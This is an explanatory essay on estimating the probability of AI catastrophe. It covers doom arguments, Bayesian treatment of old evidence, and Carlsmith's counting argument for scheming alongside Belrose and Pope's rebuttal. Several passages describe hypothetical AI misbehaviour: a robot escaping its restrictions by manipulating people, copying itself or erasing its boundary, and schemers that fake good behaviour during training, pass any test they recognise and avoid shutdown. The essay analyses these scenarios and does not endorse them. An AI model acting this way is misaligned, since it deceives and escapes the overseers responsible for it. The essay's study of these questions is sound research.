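Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with an example in which Alice has built a rocket and pointed it at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time it gets there. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, even if it is accurate in other ways, but a crude model with a moving Moon might. They go through a common argument for doom in the same way, asking what each step requires.

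| Step in the argument | What the model needs | A model without it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Things people care about that are not basic units of the model | An agent with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| An agent with a wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources | Surroundings that the agent can dismantle | The virtual conference site Gather Town, whose parts are inert |
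| Enough disruption kills everyone | An outcome that represents human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space without people |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful agent | A way around them, such as people the agent can manipulate or the ability to copy itself | A copy of Earth in the video game Minecraft |

They illustrate the last step with a powerful robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone to carry out its instructions, upload a copy of its code to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk.

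The model's builders must also at least try to represent reality accurately. For a rigorous answer, a team of excellent experts must be able to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Experts can do this for some versions of poker, but those games lack most of the required features in the table. The real world has all of them, but nobody can calculate optimal strategies for it. Each condition seems to make the model more complicated, so a model that meets all of them may be too hard to analyse. If experiments are also too dangerous, a real risk could be "invisible to current scientific methods".

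Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't prove that no manageable model exists. They also suggest that researchers might split the problem into parts and study each in a simpler model. A useful forecast may not need optimal strategies either. Physicists studying whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air relied on pessimistic estimates.

A model that passed every test would also leave much of p(doom) uncertain. The hypothesis is about an agent that can optimise without limit, and it does not specify how powerful a real AI would have to be for the argument to apply.

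### Agreeing beforehand what would count

If the evidence doesn't determine a single probability, forecasters can give a less precise answer. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is then somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades the quality of the evidence and which way it points, because exact probabilities are hard to justify. Both methods describe the uncertainty more accurately than a single figure such as 15%, but they don't bring people with different priors closer to agreement.

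*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes a way to do that. Rivals should agree in advance on a precursor, an observable event that has to happen before a catastrophe can. The essay's example is an AI that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. The rivals must also agree which way the event would move their estimates, or those estimates could end up further apart, as with the exploits.

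Suppose they agree that this event has a 50% chance of happening within five years if doom is coming and a 5% chance otherwise. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 10, so the person who started at 10% moves to 53% and the person who started at 80% moves to 98%. If it doesn't, they move to about 5.5% and 68%. The five-year limit matters because if the theory of doom predicts only that the precursor will come eventually, its absence so far is only weak evidence against the theory.

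Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* suggests where to look for such events, although it objects to p(doom) itself. It distinguishes the final estimate of extinction from nearer estimates that researchers can check, such as under what conditions models deceive people and how often current safety techniques fail.

Rosenberg and colleagues had already tried something similar in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find questions, most of which would be answered by 2030, that would change their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants spent eight weeks on this, and the typical sceptic worked for 80 hours. The median estimate of the concerned group fell from 25% to 20%, and that of the sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

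One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, and the concerned group would worry less without one. But the answer would narrow the gap between the two groups by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

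Part of the difficulty was that the two groups wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs that visibly seek power. Scientists who test rival theories together have a related problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a joint test of theories of consciousness, warns that searching for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to one that tests only a side issue. Even a good test may not change people's minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

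Some theories of doom, such as those in which an AI hides its aims until it is sure to win, may not allow any useful precursor.

The forecasters' answers nevertheless count against the assumption that every likelihood ratio will stay near 1. For at least half of the people in each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. In their example of a question this strong, an event with a 20% chance of happening would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.4%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. In their example for a concerned person, a different event would lower the estimate from 25% to 6.2%, a ratio of about 5 in favour of safety. The forecasters could be wrong about how much such events should change their estimates.

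## Whether an argument can change a probability without new data

The forecasters who worked with Rosenberg and Karger looked for future events that would change their minds. People also change their minds about AI after hearing an argument, and an argument for doom often contains no new observations, only premises they already knew or could have looked up. If only Bayesian evidence should change a probability, it isn't obvious why such an argument should change their estimate.

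Scientists have often become more confident in a theory without any new data, and they seem to have been right to. This counts against the view that arguments are worthless, which someone could conclude if they think evidence must be historical.

### Mercury's orbit

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with every orbit. By the 1860s astronomers knew that it shifts roughly a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the difference. He hadn't designed the theory to do so, and he wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations.

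The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians can't explain why this result should have made Einstein more confident. Let *H* be general relativity and *E* the observed orbit. Everyone already knew *E*, so its probability was 1, and it was also 1 on the assumption that *H* is true. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H) \times P(E \mid H)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(H) \times 1}{1} = P(H)$$

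If only new data can change a probability, then showing that a theory explains facts already known leaves the theory exactly as probable as before. By the same reasoning, Newton's theory of gravity gained no support when he showed that it fitted Kepler's laws, which were decades old.

In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, Jefferys says that Glymour made an elementary error. A common reply to Glymour is to ask how much the evidence would have raised your confidence if you hadn't already known it. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber accepts that some version of this reply can explain why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for relativity. But it doesn't explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915, when the observations were more than fifty years old.

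Garber answers that Einstein did learn something in 1915, namely that his theory implies the observed orbit. Bayesians usually leave no room for this kind of learning, because they assume that a rational person already knows every logical truth. Their reason is that a rational person shouldn't accept a bet that loses in every possible world, as any bet against a logical truth does. Garber suggests applying Bayesian theory to one small problem at a time. Within that problem, "the theory implies the evidence" is a statement that may be true or false. A scientist can be unsure of it, as long as being certain of both the theory and the implication would make her certain of the evidence.

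In his numerical example, a scientist is already certain of the evidence and has these probabilities:

| | Theory true | Theory false |
|---|---|---|
| Theory implies the evidence | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Theory doesn't imply it | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If she proves the implication, only the top row remains, and the theory's probability rises from 40% to 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The proof has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, because she gave the implication a probability of 75% if the theory is true and about 17% if it is false. The engineer at the dam could learn the same way. She might have had soil tests and seepage figures in her files for years, and raise her estimate only when a colleague shows her what they imply together.

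Finding that a theory explains known evidence adds no support if its inventor built it to fit that evidence. In that case, Garber says, the evidence already affected the probability the inventor gave the theory at the start. So someone who designs a theory of AI drives to explain known cases of blackmail and cheating can't claim extra support when the theory explains them.

Glymour largely accepted Garber's answer but thought the probabilities were the least interesting part. He wanted to know what kind of connection to a theory makes evidence relevant. Garber replied that Glymour's own account made such connections too easy to find, because a suitable extra assumption can link almost any hypothesis to almost any data, even an equation in physics to figures from a sociological study. Arguments about AI carry the same risk, since people can make almost anything a model does fit a story about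 doom or safety if they can add assumptions freely.

The problem of old evidence doesn't arise in Solomonoff induction, because the ideal predictor includes every computable hypothesis, and what each one predicts, from the start. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that if someone using an approximation thinks of a new hypothesis, it gets a prior based on its complexity. The old data then count for or against it as if it had always been on the list. A hypothesis that fits the data only by storing a copy of them gets a lower prior because of its length.

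People can learn from an argument about AI because they haven't worked out everything that follows from what they already know. A predictor that had worked all of this out would learn nothing from the argument.

### Learning by thinking

Thinking can also change a probability without producing a proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer whose program you know. You can't work out its output by thinking if it depends on a coin toss you didn't see, but you can if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about pi, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

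Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. As the market runs, a slow process proves theorems. The prices are good enough if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

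Suppose a share pays $1 if a particular digit of pi is a 7, and the digit is too far along for anyone to calculate quickly. About one digit in ten is a 7, so if such shares kept selling for 30 cents, a trader could make money indefinitely by selling them. To prevent this, prices have to settle near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that it learns to recognise many patterns in mathematics long before anyone can prove the individual statements. But these guarantees apply in the long run, and the algorithm may take extremely long to reach that point. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". The result shows that a reasoner can learn from thought in a principled way, but it doesn't establish how far to trust a particular argument about AI.

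### Counting the goals an AI might have

One well-known argument of this kind concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training because it wants to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) puts the chance of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use methods like those of 2023 to train advanced AIs that pursue goals and understand their own situation. He says the number comes from his gut and considers his analysis more important.

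He takes scheming seriously partly because of the counting argument. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each training episode. To score well without scheming, the AI needs a fairly specific goal: the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. But a schemer could want almost anything, such as to maximize the number of paperclips or staples over all of time, and collect coins only to get through training with that goal intact. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to the other ways of scoring well. The strict version of the argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer.

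Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version because it ignores how strongly training selects among goals. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but people still build cars. He imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and supposes that each training step can at least halve the number of goals still possible. A hundred steps could then overcome the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

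Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training will avoid it. The number of goals that could lead to the behavior still matters. An AI could play along with training because it wants the company's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility significant weight just because it is conceivable. He admits that the argument is "unprincipled and informal" and worries that it persuades him mainly because people around him take scheming seriously.

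### Why don't neural networks overfit?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same counting reasoning falsely implies that trained neural networks will almost always overfit, meaning that they learn their training examples but do badly on new ones. It implies this because far more functions fit the training examples but fail on new cases than fit the examples and also get new cases right.

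One illustration is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. The share of those functions that also get more than half of the other problems right is roughly one divided by a number with 185 million digits. Yet trained networks do learn to add pairs of numbers that weren't in their training examples.

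Bad networks are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Some of these were very similar to the good networks that ordinary training produces. In one experiment, ordinary training passed through a region full of bad networks and ended at a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples.

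Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which tells people to give every possibility the same probability if they have no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Joseph Bertrand illustrated this with a puzzle that asks how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is 1/3 if we draw the line through two random points on the edge, 1/2 if we draw it at a right angle to a radius, through a random point on that radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole disc. Anyone counting an AI's possible goals first has to make the same choice about what to treat as equally likely.

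Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument doesn't by itself justify such a low number, but they also briefly give some positive reasons. For example, they say that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape. If there were a 5% chance that they were wrong, and a 10% chance of scheming in that case, the overall chance of scheming would already be about 0.6%.

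### How much the failure of one count shows

Carlsmith replied with an example in which Bob goes to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it would be strange to be confident that he didn't have Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have wrongly led us to expect that he went to the cinema, but we still wouldn't know much about what he likes to eat.

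Carlsmith similarly argued that training could avoid overfitting and still produce schemers. To rule this out, someone would have to identify what training favours and show that schemers lack it. If training favours simplicity, that might even help schemers, because they can have very simple goals.

Networks can generalise well and still scheme, but overfitting and scheming are related because both depend on which network gradient descent selects. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that counting possible networks is a good guide to what training produces. If it is, she gives overfitting a 90% chance and scheming a 60% chance. If it isn't, she gives them 30% and 5%. Her overall estimate for scheming is 32.5%. Learning that networks don't overfit lowers the chance that counting is a good guide to 12.5%, and if the two outcomes are otherwise unrelated, her estimate for scheming falls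 to about 12%. The failure of the counting argument for overfitting is therefore evidence against the counting argument for scheming, but it doesn't bring her estimate close to zero.

Another reader objected that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers worked out how to train them. Someone who predicted overfitting before then might often have been right. Belrose and Pope's own evidence gives this some support. They say that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, the opposite of what the counting argument predicts, but a footnote limits the claim to networks trained with a particular method of adjusting settings to width.

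Scheming might also be avoidable once people find the right methods. But researchers could check for overfitting by testing the network on examples they had held back, whereas a schemer would try to pass any test it recognised.

The comments on Belrose and Pope's essay include a more hopeful example. An AI trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to teach the AI to look for it, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes.

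Some defenders of counting arguments say that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so anyone who counts settings should expect networks to find simple patterns that also work on new examples. This removes the false prediction about overfitting, but the defenders then need to show that more settings produce schemers than non-schemers, and nobody knows how to count those settings.

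Carlsmith doubts that having a simpler goal would help a schemer much. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, so each concept takes up at most about a millionth of the model. A schemer would save even less, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to pretend to want it too.

In May 2026, people were still arguing about what to count. In one online discussion, a defender of counting said that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any method that wasn't designed to favour them. A critic replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, but evolution can easily favour legs. The defender agreed that almost all the work lies in finding out how training changes the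 initial odds. The critic agreed that counting provides some evidence, but thought it should change people's views less the further the method of counting is from how developers train these systems.

### When an argument should carry weight

Garber's scientist had a proof, but arguments about AI are almost never proofs. Their weight depends on how much easier it is to find a convincing argument of the same form for a true conclusion than for a false one. Suppose people can find one for 90% of true conclusions and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so someone who started at 10% should move to about 14%. If people can instead find one for only 9% of false conclusions, the ratio is 10, and the same person should move to about 53%.

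People can estimate these rates only by using the same form of reasoning on questions whose answers they can check. Garrabrant and colleagues recommend a similar approach in mathematics, which is to judge an unproved claim by how often claims like it are true when we know nothing else about it. The premises also need support from observation, because a conclusion validly drawn from a guess is still a guess.

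The physicists' argument that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the air does well by this standard. They took most of their premises from tested physics, and comparing energy gains with losses works in many measurable systems. The strict counting argument does badly because the same reasoning gives the wrong answer about overfitting. The hazy version is harder to judge because it leaves open how much the number of goals should matter, and so makes no clear prediction to check.

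Both versions also depend on the premise that an AI can protect its goal by playing along with training. Carlsmith himself questions this by imagining that he stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him better at stacking. He might come out obsessed with bricks, or wanting to give to a different charity. Training could likewise change a schemer's goal while it pretends, which would make scheming less worthwhile. Researchers can investigate this by training models and checking whether their goals survive, and the results could strengthen or weaken the counting argument even if nobody settles how to count goals.

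The same test should apply to Belrose and Pope's optimism. They argue that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalise the way people want, because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. This reasoning has worked for many tasks where people can check the results, but nobody has checked it on a model capable of seizing power.

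## How to reason from evidence one expects to see later

Nobody has seen how a model capable of seizing power behaves, but many people already have expectations about the models that will come before it. One person says the next model will probably frighten her, and another says the evidence of danger will arrive soon. What people expect to observe limits the probabilities they can reasonably hold today, even though the weak historical rule correctly prevents them from treating a future observation as evidence.

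### The average of later probabilities

The limit follows from the law of total probability. An observation *E* will either happen or not, so for any hypothesis *H*

$$P(H) = P(E) \times P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E) \times P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the two probabilities a person might hold after looking, each weighted by the chance that she ends up holding it. That average must equal the probability she holds now. In debates about AI, this old result is called "conservation of expected evidence", after Yudkowsky's essay of that name.

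The engineer at the dam started with an estimate of 5% and had about a 7.8% chance of finding cloudy water. Cloudy water would raise her estimate to 39%, and clear water would lower it to about 2.2%. The average of those two estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, is exactly 5%.

She can't raise her probability of erosion to 39% today just because she might find cloudy water tomorrow. If she were already certain of finding it, finding it wouldn't change her probability at all. But what she expects to find has to be consistent with her current probability. Since sound dams rarely produce cloudy water, she can give it an even chance only if she already puts erosion at about 82%. If she puts erosion at 5%, she has to expect clear water.

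Yudkowsky's essay begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts treated an evil life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, because witches were thought to try to seem virtuous. These findings can't both raise the probability of guilt, because the average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each finding is, must equal the starting probability. Someone who treats a model's threats as evidence of hostile aims, and its politeness as evidence that it is hiding such aims, makes the same mistake. Politeness may be almost no evidence either way, but if threats would raise the estimated probability of hostile aims, their absence must lower it at least slightly.

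A test can be useful even if only one of its results is conclusive. Abram Demski points out in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* that the possibility of seeing a piece of evidence is balanced by the possibility of not seeing it, which may just mean that nothing happens. Suppose a test flags 20% of scheming models and never flags an honest one, and someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. There is a 2% chance that the test will flag the model and raise her estimate to 100%, and a 98% chance that it won't, which should lower her estimate to about 8.2%. Each negative result is therefore slight evidence that a model is honest, though never proof.

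### How likely a large increase can be

Suppose someone puts doom at 5% and says there is a 50% chance that she will be at 20% after the next model comes out. Even if she would drop to zero in every other case, her later probabilities would average 10%, so she can't coherently be at 5% now. If *c* is her chance of reaching 20%, then

$$0.05 \ge c \times 0.20, \quad \text{so} \quad c \le 0.25$$

The highest chance she can coherently give to reaching 20% is 25%, and only if every other outcome would lower her estimate to zero. If a reassuring model would lower it only to 3%, the chance of reaching 20% is about 12%.

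Someone who assigns a claim probability *p* can give at most a *p*/*q* chance to later raising it to a higher probability *q*. The same limit applies to the chance that she ever reaches *q*, because she could apply the same reasoning to the first moment she gets there.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith uses this bound to question very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad had suggested a risk of one in five million, though he later called this too generous and doubted that estimating the risk made sense. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that they will ever raise it to 1%. If seeing an impressive new model would raise their estimate to 1%, they should have thought such a model almost impossible beforehand.

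Carlsmith also imagines someone who puts the probability of doom below 1 in 1,000 because no journal like *Nature* has published the argument for it. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above 1 in 1,000. By the same reasoning, someone who is 99.99% confident of doom should see no more than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

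The arithmetic is less useful when the stated probabilities barely reflect what a person believes. Carlsmith imagines someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50 and a second later says one in 10^40. Her answer changes because she has no feeling for numbers that small, not because she has received astonishing evidence in between. The same may be true of someone who says "one in a million" about AI to mean "I don't believe it".

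### Why expected fear should count now

Carlsmith wrote the essay because he had noticed that when a company releases a better model, many people who try it become much more worried about doom. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But if they expected it to be about that good, they could have been worried beforehand.

He gives an example with GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the model is far away and doesn't feel real, so she guesses that even a scary one would raise her probability only to 20%. This gives her 18% today, less than half the 42% that her later reaction implies.

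Someone who misjudges how she will respond to future evidence can commit to a bet that she later considers bad. Suppose she agrees to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in the event of doom, assuming someone could collect. She expects to value the ticket at $20 by then, so the deal looks good to her. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, she values the ticket at $50 but has to sell it for $30.

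Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5% and the chance that someone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied that if he ever faced such systems, he would on average put the danger at only about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be far more scared than that.

The direction in which a rational person's estimate will move can be very predictable, even though the average change has to be zero. Carlsmith and Demski both reject the conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that she can never predict the direction. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of dropping to 10%, so she can predict an increase. She can't move to 50% in advance, because the large but unlikely fall exactly balances the small but likely rise.

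People should usually expect new evidence to move them towards what they already believe. In an example from *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, two rival theories each start with a probability of 50%. On average, the data will raise the first theory's probability to 60% if it is true and lower it to 40% if the second is true. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely should therefore usually expect to become less worried over time. If she secretly expects to become more worried, Carlsmith suggests that her current estimate of the probability of doom may be too low.

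He describes an exception, in which people on a boat are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, they think it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is now 8%, and they are 80% sure that the sign will be missing and the risk will rise to 10%, although they also expect to survive. A person who thinks AGI is likely, but doom unlikely even with AGI, is in a similar position. She should expect to become somewhat more worried as AGI gets closer, and later to calm down if it proves safe. But the missing sign only justifies going from 8% to 10%. If someone goes to 50% when the sign is missing, either her earlier estimate was wrong or she has learned something else.

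A theory with a steady yearly risk has the opposite effect. One of Carlsmith's readers imagined a 1% chance of doom every year until 2050, and none after that. With 24 years left, the chance of doom is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%. After 12 safe years it is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. Anyone who accepts the theory can predict this decline with 89% confidence, but she can't lower her estimate now, because there is an 11% chance that doom will happen in the first 12 years:

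$$0.886 \times 11.4\% + 0.114 \times 100\% \approx 21.4\%$$

The second term covers worlds where nobody is left to hold the belief, which makes it harder to say what survivors can learn from having survived.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Estimates that rise and then collapse can look like a series of mistakes. Public estimates of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth followed this pattern in early 2025. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, and an impact could devastate a city. By 27 January, the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had reached 1.2%, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025). The later estimates come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and from the European Space Agency's *Asteroid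 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) and blog.

| Date in February 2025 | NASA | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 18 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 19 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 20–21 | 0.28% | 0.16% |
| 23–25 | 0.004% | 0.001% |

NASA had never recorded an impact probability as high as 3.1% for an asteroid that large. The Star's *Ever-shifting odds of an asteroid strike* (2025) reports that the figure had fallen from 1.7% to 1.4% in one day at the start of February before rising again.

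Geometry explains why the estimate rose before it fell. Astronomers knew that the asteroid would cross a certain line in space, but not where on the line. On 6 February, ESA described the line as about 160 times as long as Earth is wide. The risk would have been about 0.6% if every point on the line had been equally likely, but the more likely points were near Earth, so the risk was 1.8%. Each new observation shortened the line. While Earth was still on it, Earth took up a larger share of it, so the estimate rose. The estimate fell to almost nothing once Earth was off the line.

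A simplified version shows why the rise was no reason to expect an impact. Suppose the asteroid could pass through any of 100 equally likely places and Earth covers two of them, so the risk is 2%. The next observation will show whether the asteroid is heading for the 75 places on and around Earth or the 25 farther away. There is a 75% chance that the risk will rise to 2/75, or about 2.7%, and a 25% chance that it will fall to zero, so the average is still 2%. The risk will probably rise after the next observation even though the asteroid has a 98% chance of missing.

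While the estimate was still rising, the statistician Thomas Lumley described the series in *Low-flying rocks* (2025) as a martingale, which means its expected next value equals its present one. The estimate had already dropped to zero in more and more of the possible futures, so it had to be higher in the others to keep the average the same.

On 6 February ESA also predicted that the risk would go on "first rising and then falling" if this asteroid behaved like earlier ones. That forecast was coherent as long as ESA wasn't too sure of it. With the risk at 1.8%, the chance that it would ever reach 2.8% was at most 64%. If ESA had been certain that the risk would reach 2.8%, it should have published 2.8% straight away.

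The same thing then happened with the Moon. NASA's estimate of the chance of a lunar impact rose from 0.8% to 1.7% in February 2025, then to about 4% after more observations that May. The James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre.

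A rising p(doom) could follow the same pattern, so its recent rise is no reason to expect further increases. But the astronomers had orbital measurements and could check their method against a long series of earlier asteroids. Someone whose p(doom) has gone from 5% to 10% to 20% can't tell from the numbers alone whether the range of possibilities is narrowing, as it did for the astronomers, or whether she is correcting an estimate that was too low from the start.

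Astronomers kept observing because the result could change what people did, even though they couldn't expect the estimate to change on average. The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares the value of choosing now with the value of choosing after a free experiment, which is never lower. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and prevents a catastrophe that would cost 100. At a risk of 20%, people should take the precaution. But if a free test will move the risk to either zero or 40%, with equal chances, they can wait and take the precaution only if the risk rises to 40%. This cuts their average cost from 10 to 5.

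Waiting is risky if the catastrophe could come before the result, or if the precaution would no longer work by then. The asteroid's possible impact was almost eight years away. People who want to wait for clearer evidence about AI assume it will arrive while there is still time to act.

### When to trust a later opinion

Carlsmith's argument requires a person to take her later opinions seriously. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this a general rule in 1984, in his paper "Belief and the Will". His reflection principle says that if you suppose that you will later give a statement *A* the probability *q*, then on that supposition you should give it *q* now:

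$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = q) = q$$

Van Fraassen's reflection principle implies that your probability today should be the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later. This is a stronger requirement than the similar theorem of conservation of expected evidence, because it applies to what you will in fact believe, for whatever reason, rather than to what you should believe after learning something. Van Fraassen defended the principle partly with a betting argument. If you violate it, a bookmaker who knows no more than you do can offer you a series of bets that each look fair when you accept them but together guarantee a loss.

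Other philosophers found cases where following it would be foolish. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. If you expect to take it tonight, you shouldn't start believing now that you will be able to fly. Carlsmith gives a more ordinary example of expected bias. A passenger with a phobia of flying knows that once she is on board, she will think a crash much more likely. She shouldn't raise her estimate while she is still at home.

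The rule also fails when someone expects to forget. William Talbott pointed out that he could be sure today that he had eaten spaghetti for dinner on a certain date, and also know that a year later he would remember only how often he ate spaghetti. He might then put the probability that he ate it on that date at 10%, but that gives him no reason to doubt it today.

Persuasion is harder to judge because it often comes with real evidence. Suppose someone plans to attend a talk by a speaker who convinces nearly everyone. She may expect to leave thinking the speaker's claim is 40% likely, but if the speaker would have been equally convincing about a false claim, the talk shouldn't change her estimate at all. Demski used to think that people should ignore the arguments of anyone who had picked a conclusion before looking for support. He now recommends working out how good a case such a person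 could be expected to make, and updating only on how much better or worse the actual case is. A case weaker than expected should lower her estimate, even if it sounds favourable.

In all these cases, the person doesn't reach the later opinion by adding new evidence to everything they know now. A weaker form of the principle still holds: people should defer to a later opinion to the extent that they expect it to rest on more information and equally good reasoning.

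An outsider may also be able to predict someone's change of mind without either of them reasoning badly. The proof in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) covers people who only partly trust the source of their information. Suppose a safety test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Someone thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. She also thinks there is an even chance that the testers are honest, and an even chance that they would report "safe" whatever they found. A warning raises her estimate to 69%, while a report of safety lowers it only to about 13%. If the testers are honest, warnings come 26% of the time, and her estimate will average about 27% after the test. An observer who knows that the testers are honest can predict this rise, but she can't, because she is unsure of their honesty and so expects her estimate to average 20%.

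### Is fear evidence?

Fear of a stronger model is evidence of doom to the extent that the fear would be less likely if AI were not heading for doom. Suppose someone puts the probability of doom at 5%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will frighten her if AI is heading for doom, and a 40% chance if it isn't, because a very capable machine is unnerving either way. Her overall chance of being frightened is then 42%. She should raise her estimate to about 9.5% if she is frightened and lower it to about 1.7% if she isn't. Her current estimate of 5% is therefore coherent even though she expects fear at nearly even odds. But if she knows that the fear would raise her estimate to 20%, she has to raise it now or decide in advance to give the fear less weight.

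Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He writes that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but that he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. He calls this a judgement call, and he applies it whether the later self is more afraid or less. When machines did things people had expected to find frightening, such as beating them at chess, people were often less alarmed than they had predicted, and someone who would defer to a more frightened later self should defer to a calmer one too.

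His trust seems more justified for some questions than for others. In an hour with a model, a person can learn a lot about what it can do, but much less about what it would do with power. In the river example, this is like learning that there is a waterfall but not how big it is. Someone who already expected very capable models should change their views little after that hour.

Fear can also come from working out the implications of what one already believes. Carlsmith recalls a paper in which researchers put 25 artificial agents into a simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. When he saw the picture in the paper, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation, although a friend had told him months earlier that such agents were coming and he hadn't doubted it. He had learned almost nothing new about the world, but the picture made him feel what he already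 believed, much as Einstein's calculation showed what general relativity implied about an orbit that astronomers already knew.

Such a realisation can justify a new estimate, but there should be a reason for the change that would have been just as good before the realisation. Carlsmith had one when he raised his 5% estimate, since he could explain why the 8% it implied was too low. The passenger with a phobia can't point to anything about the plane that would justify a new estimate.

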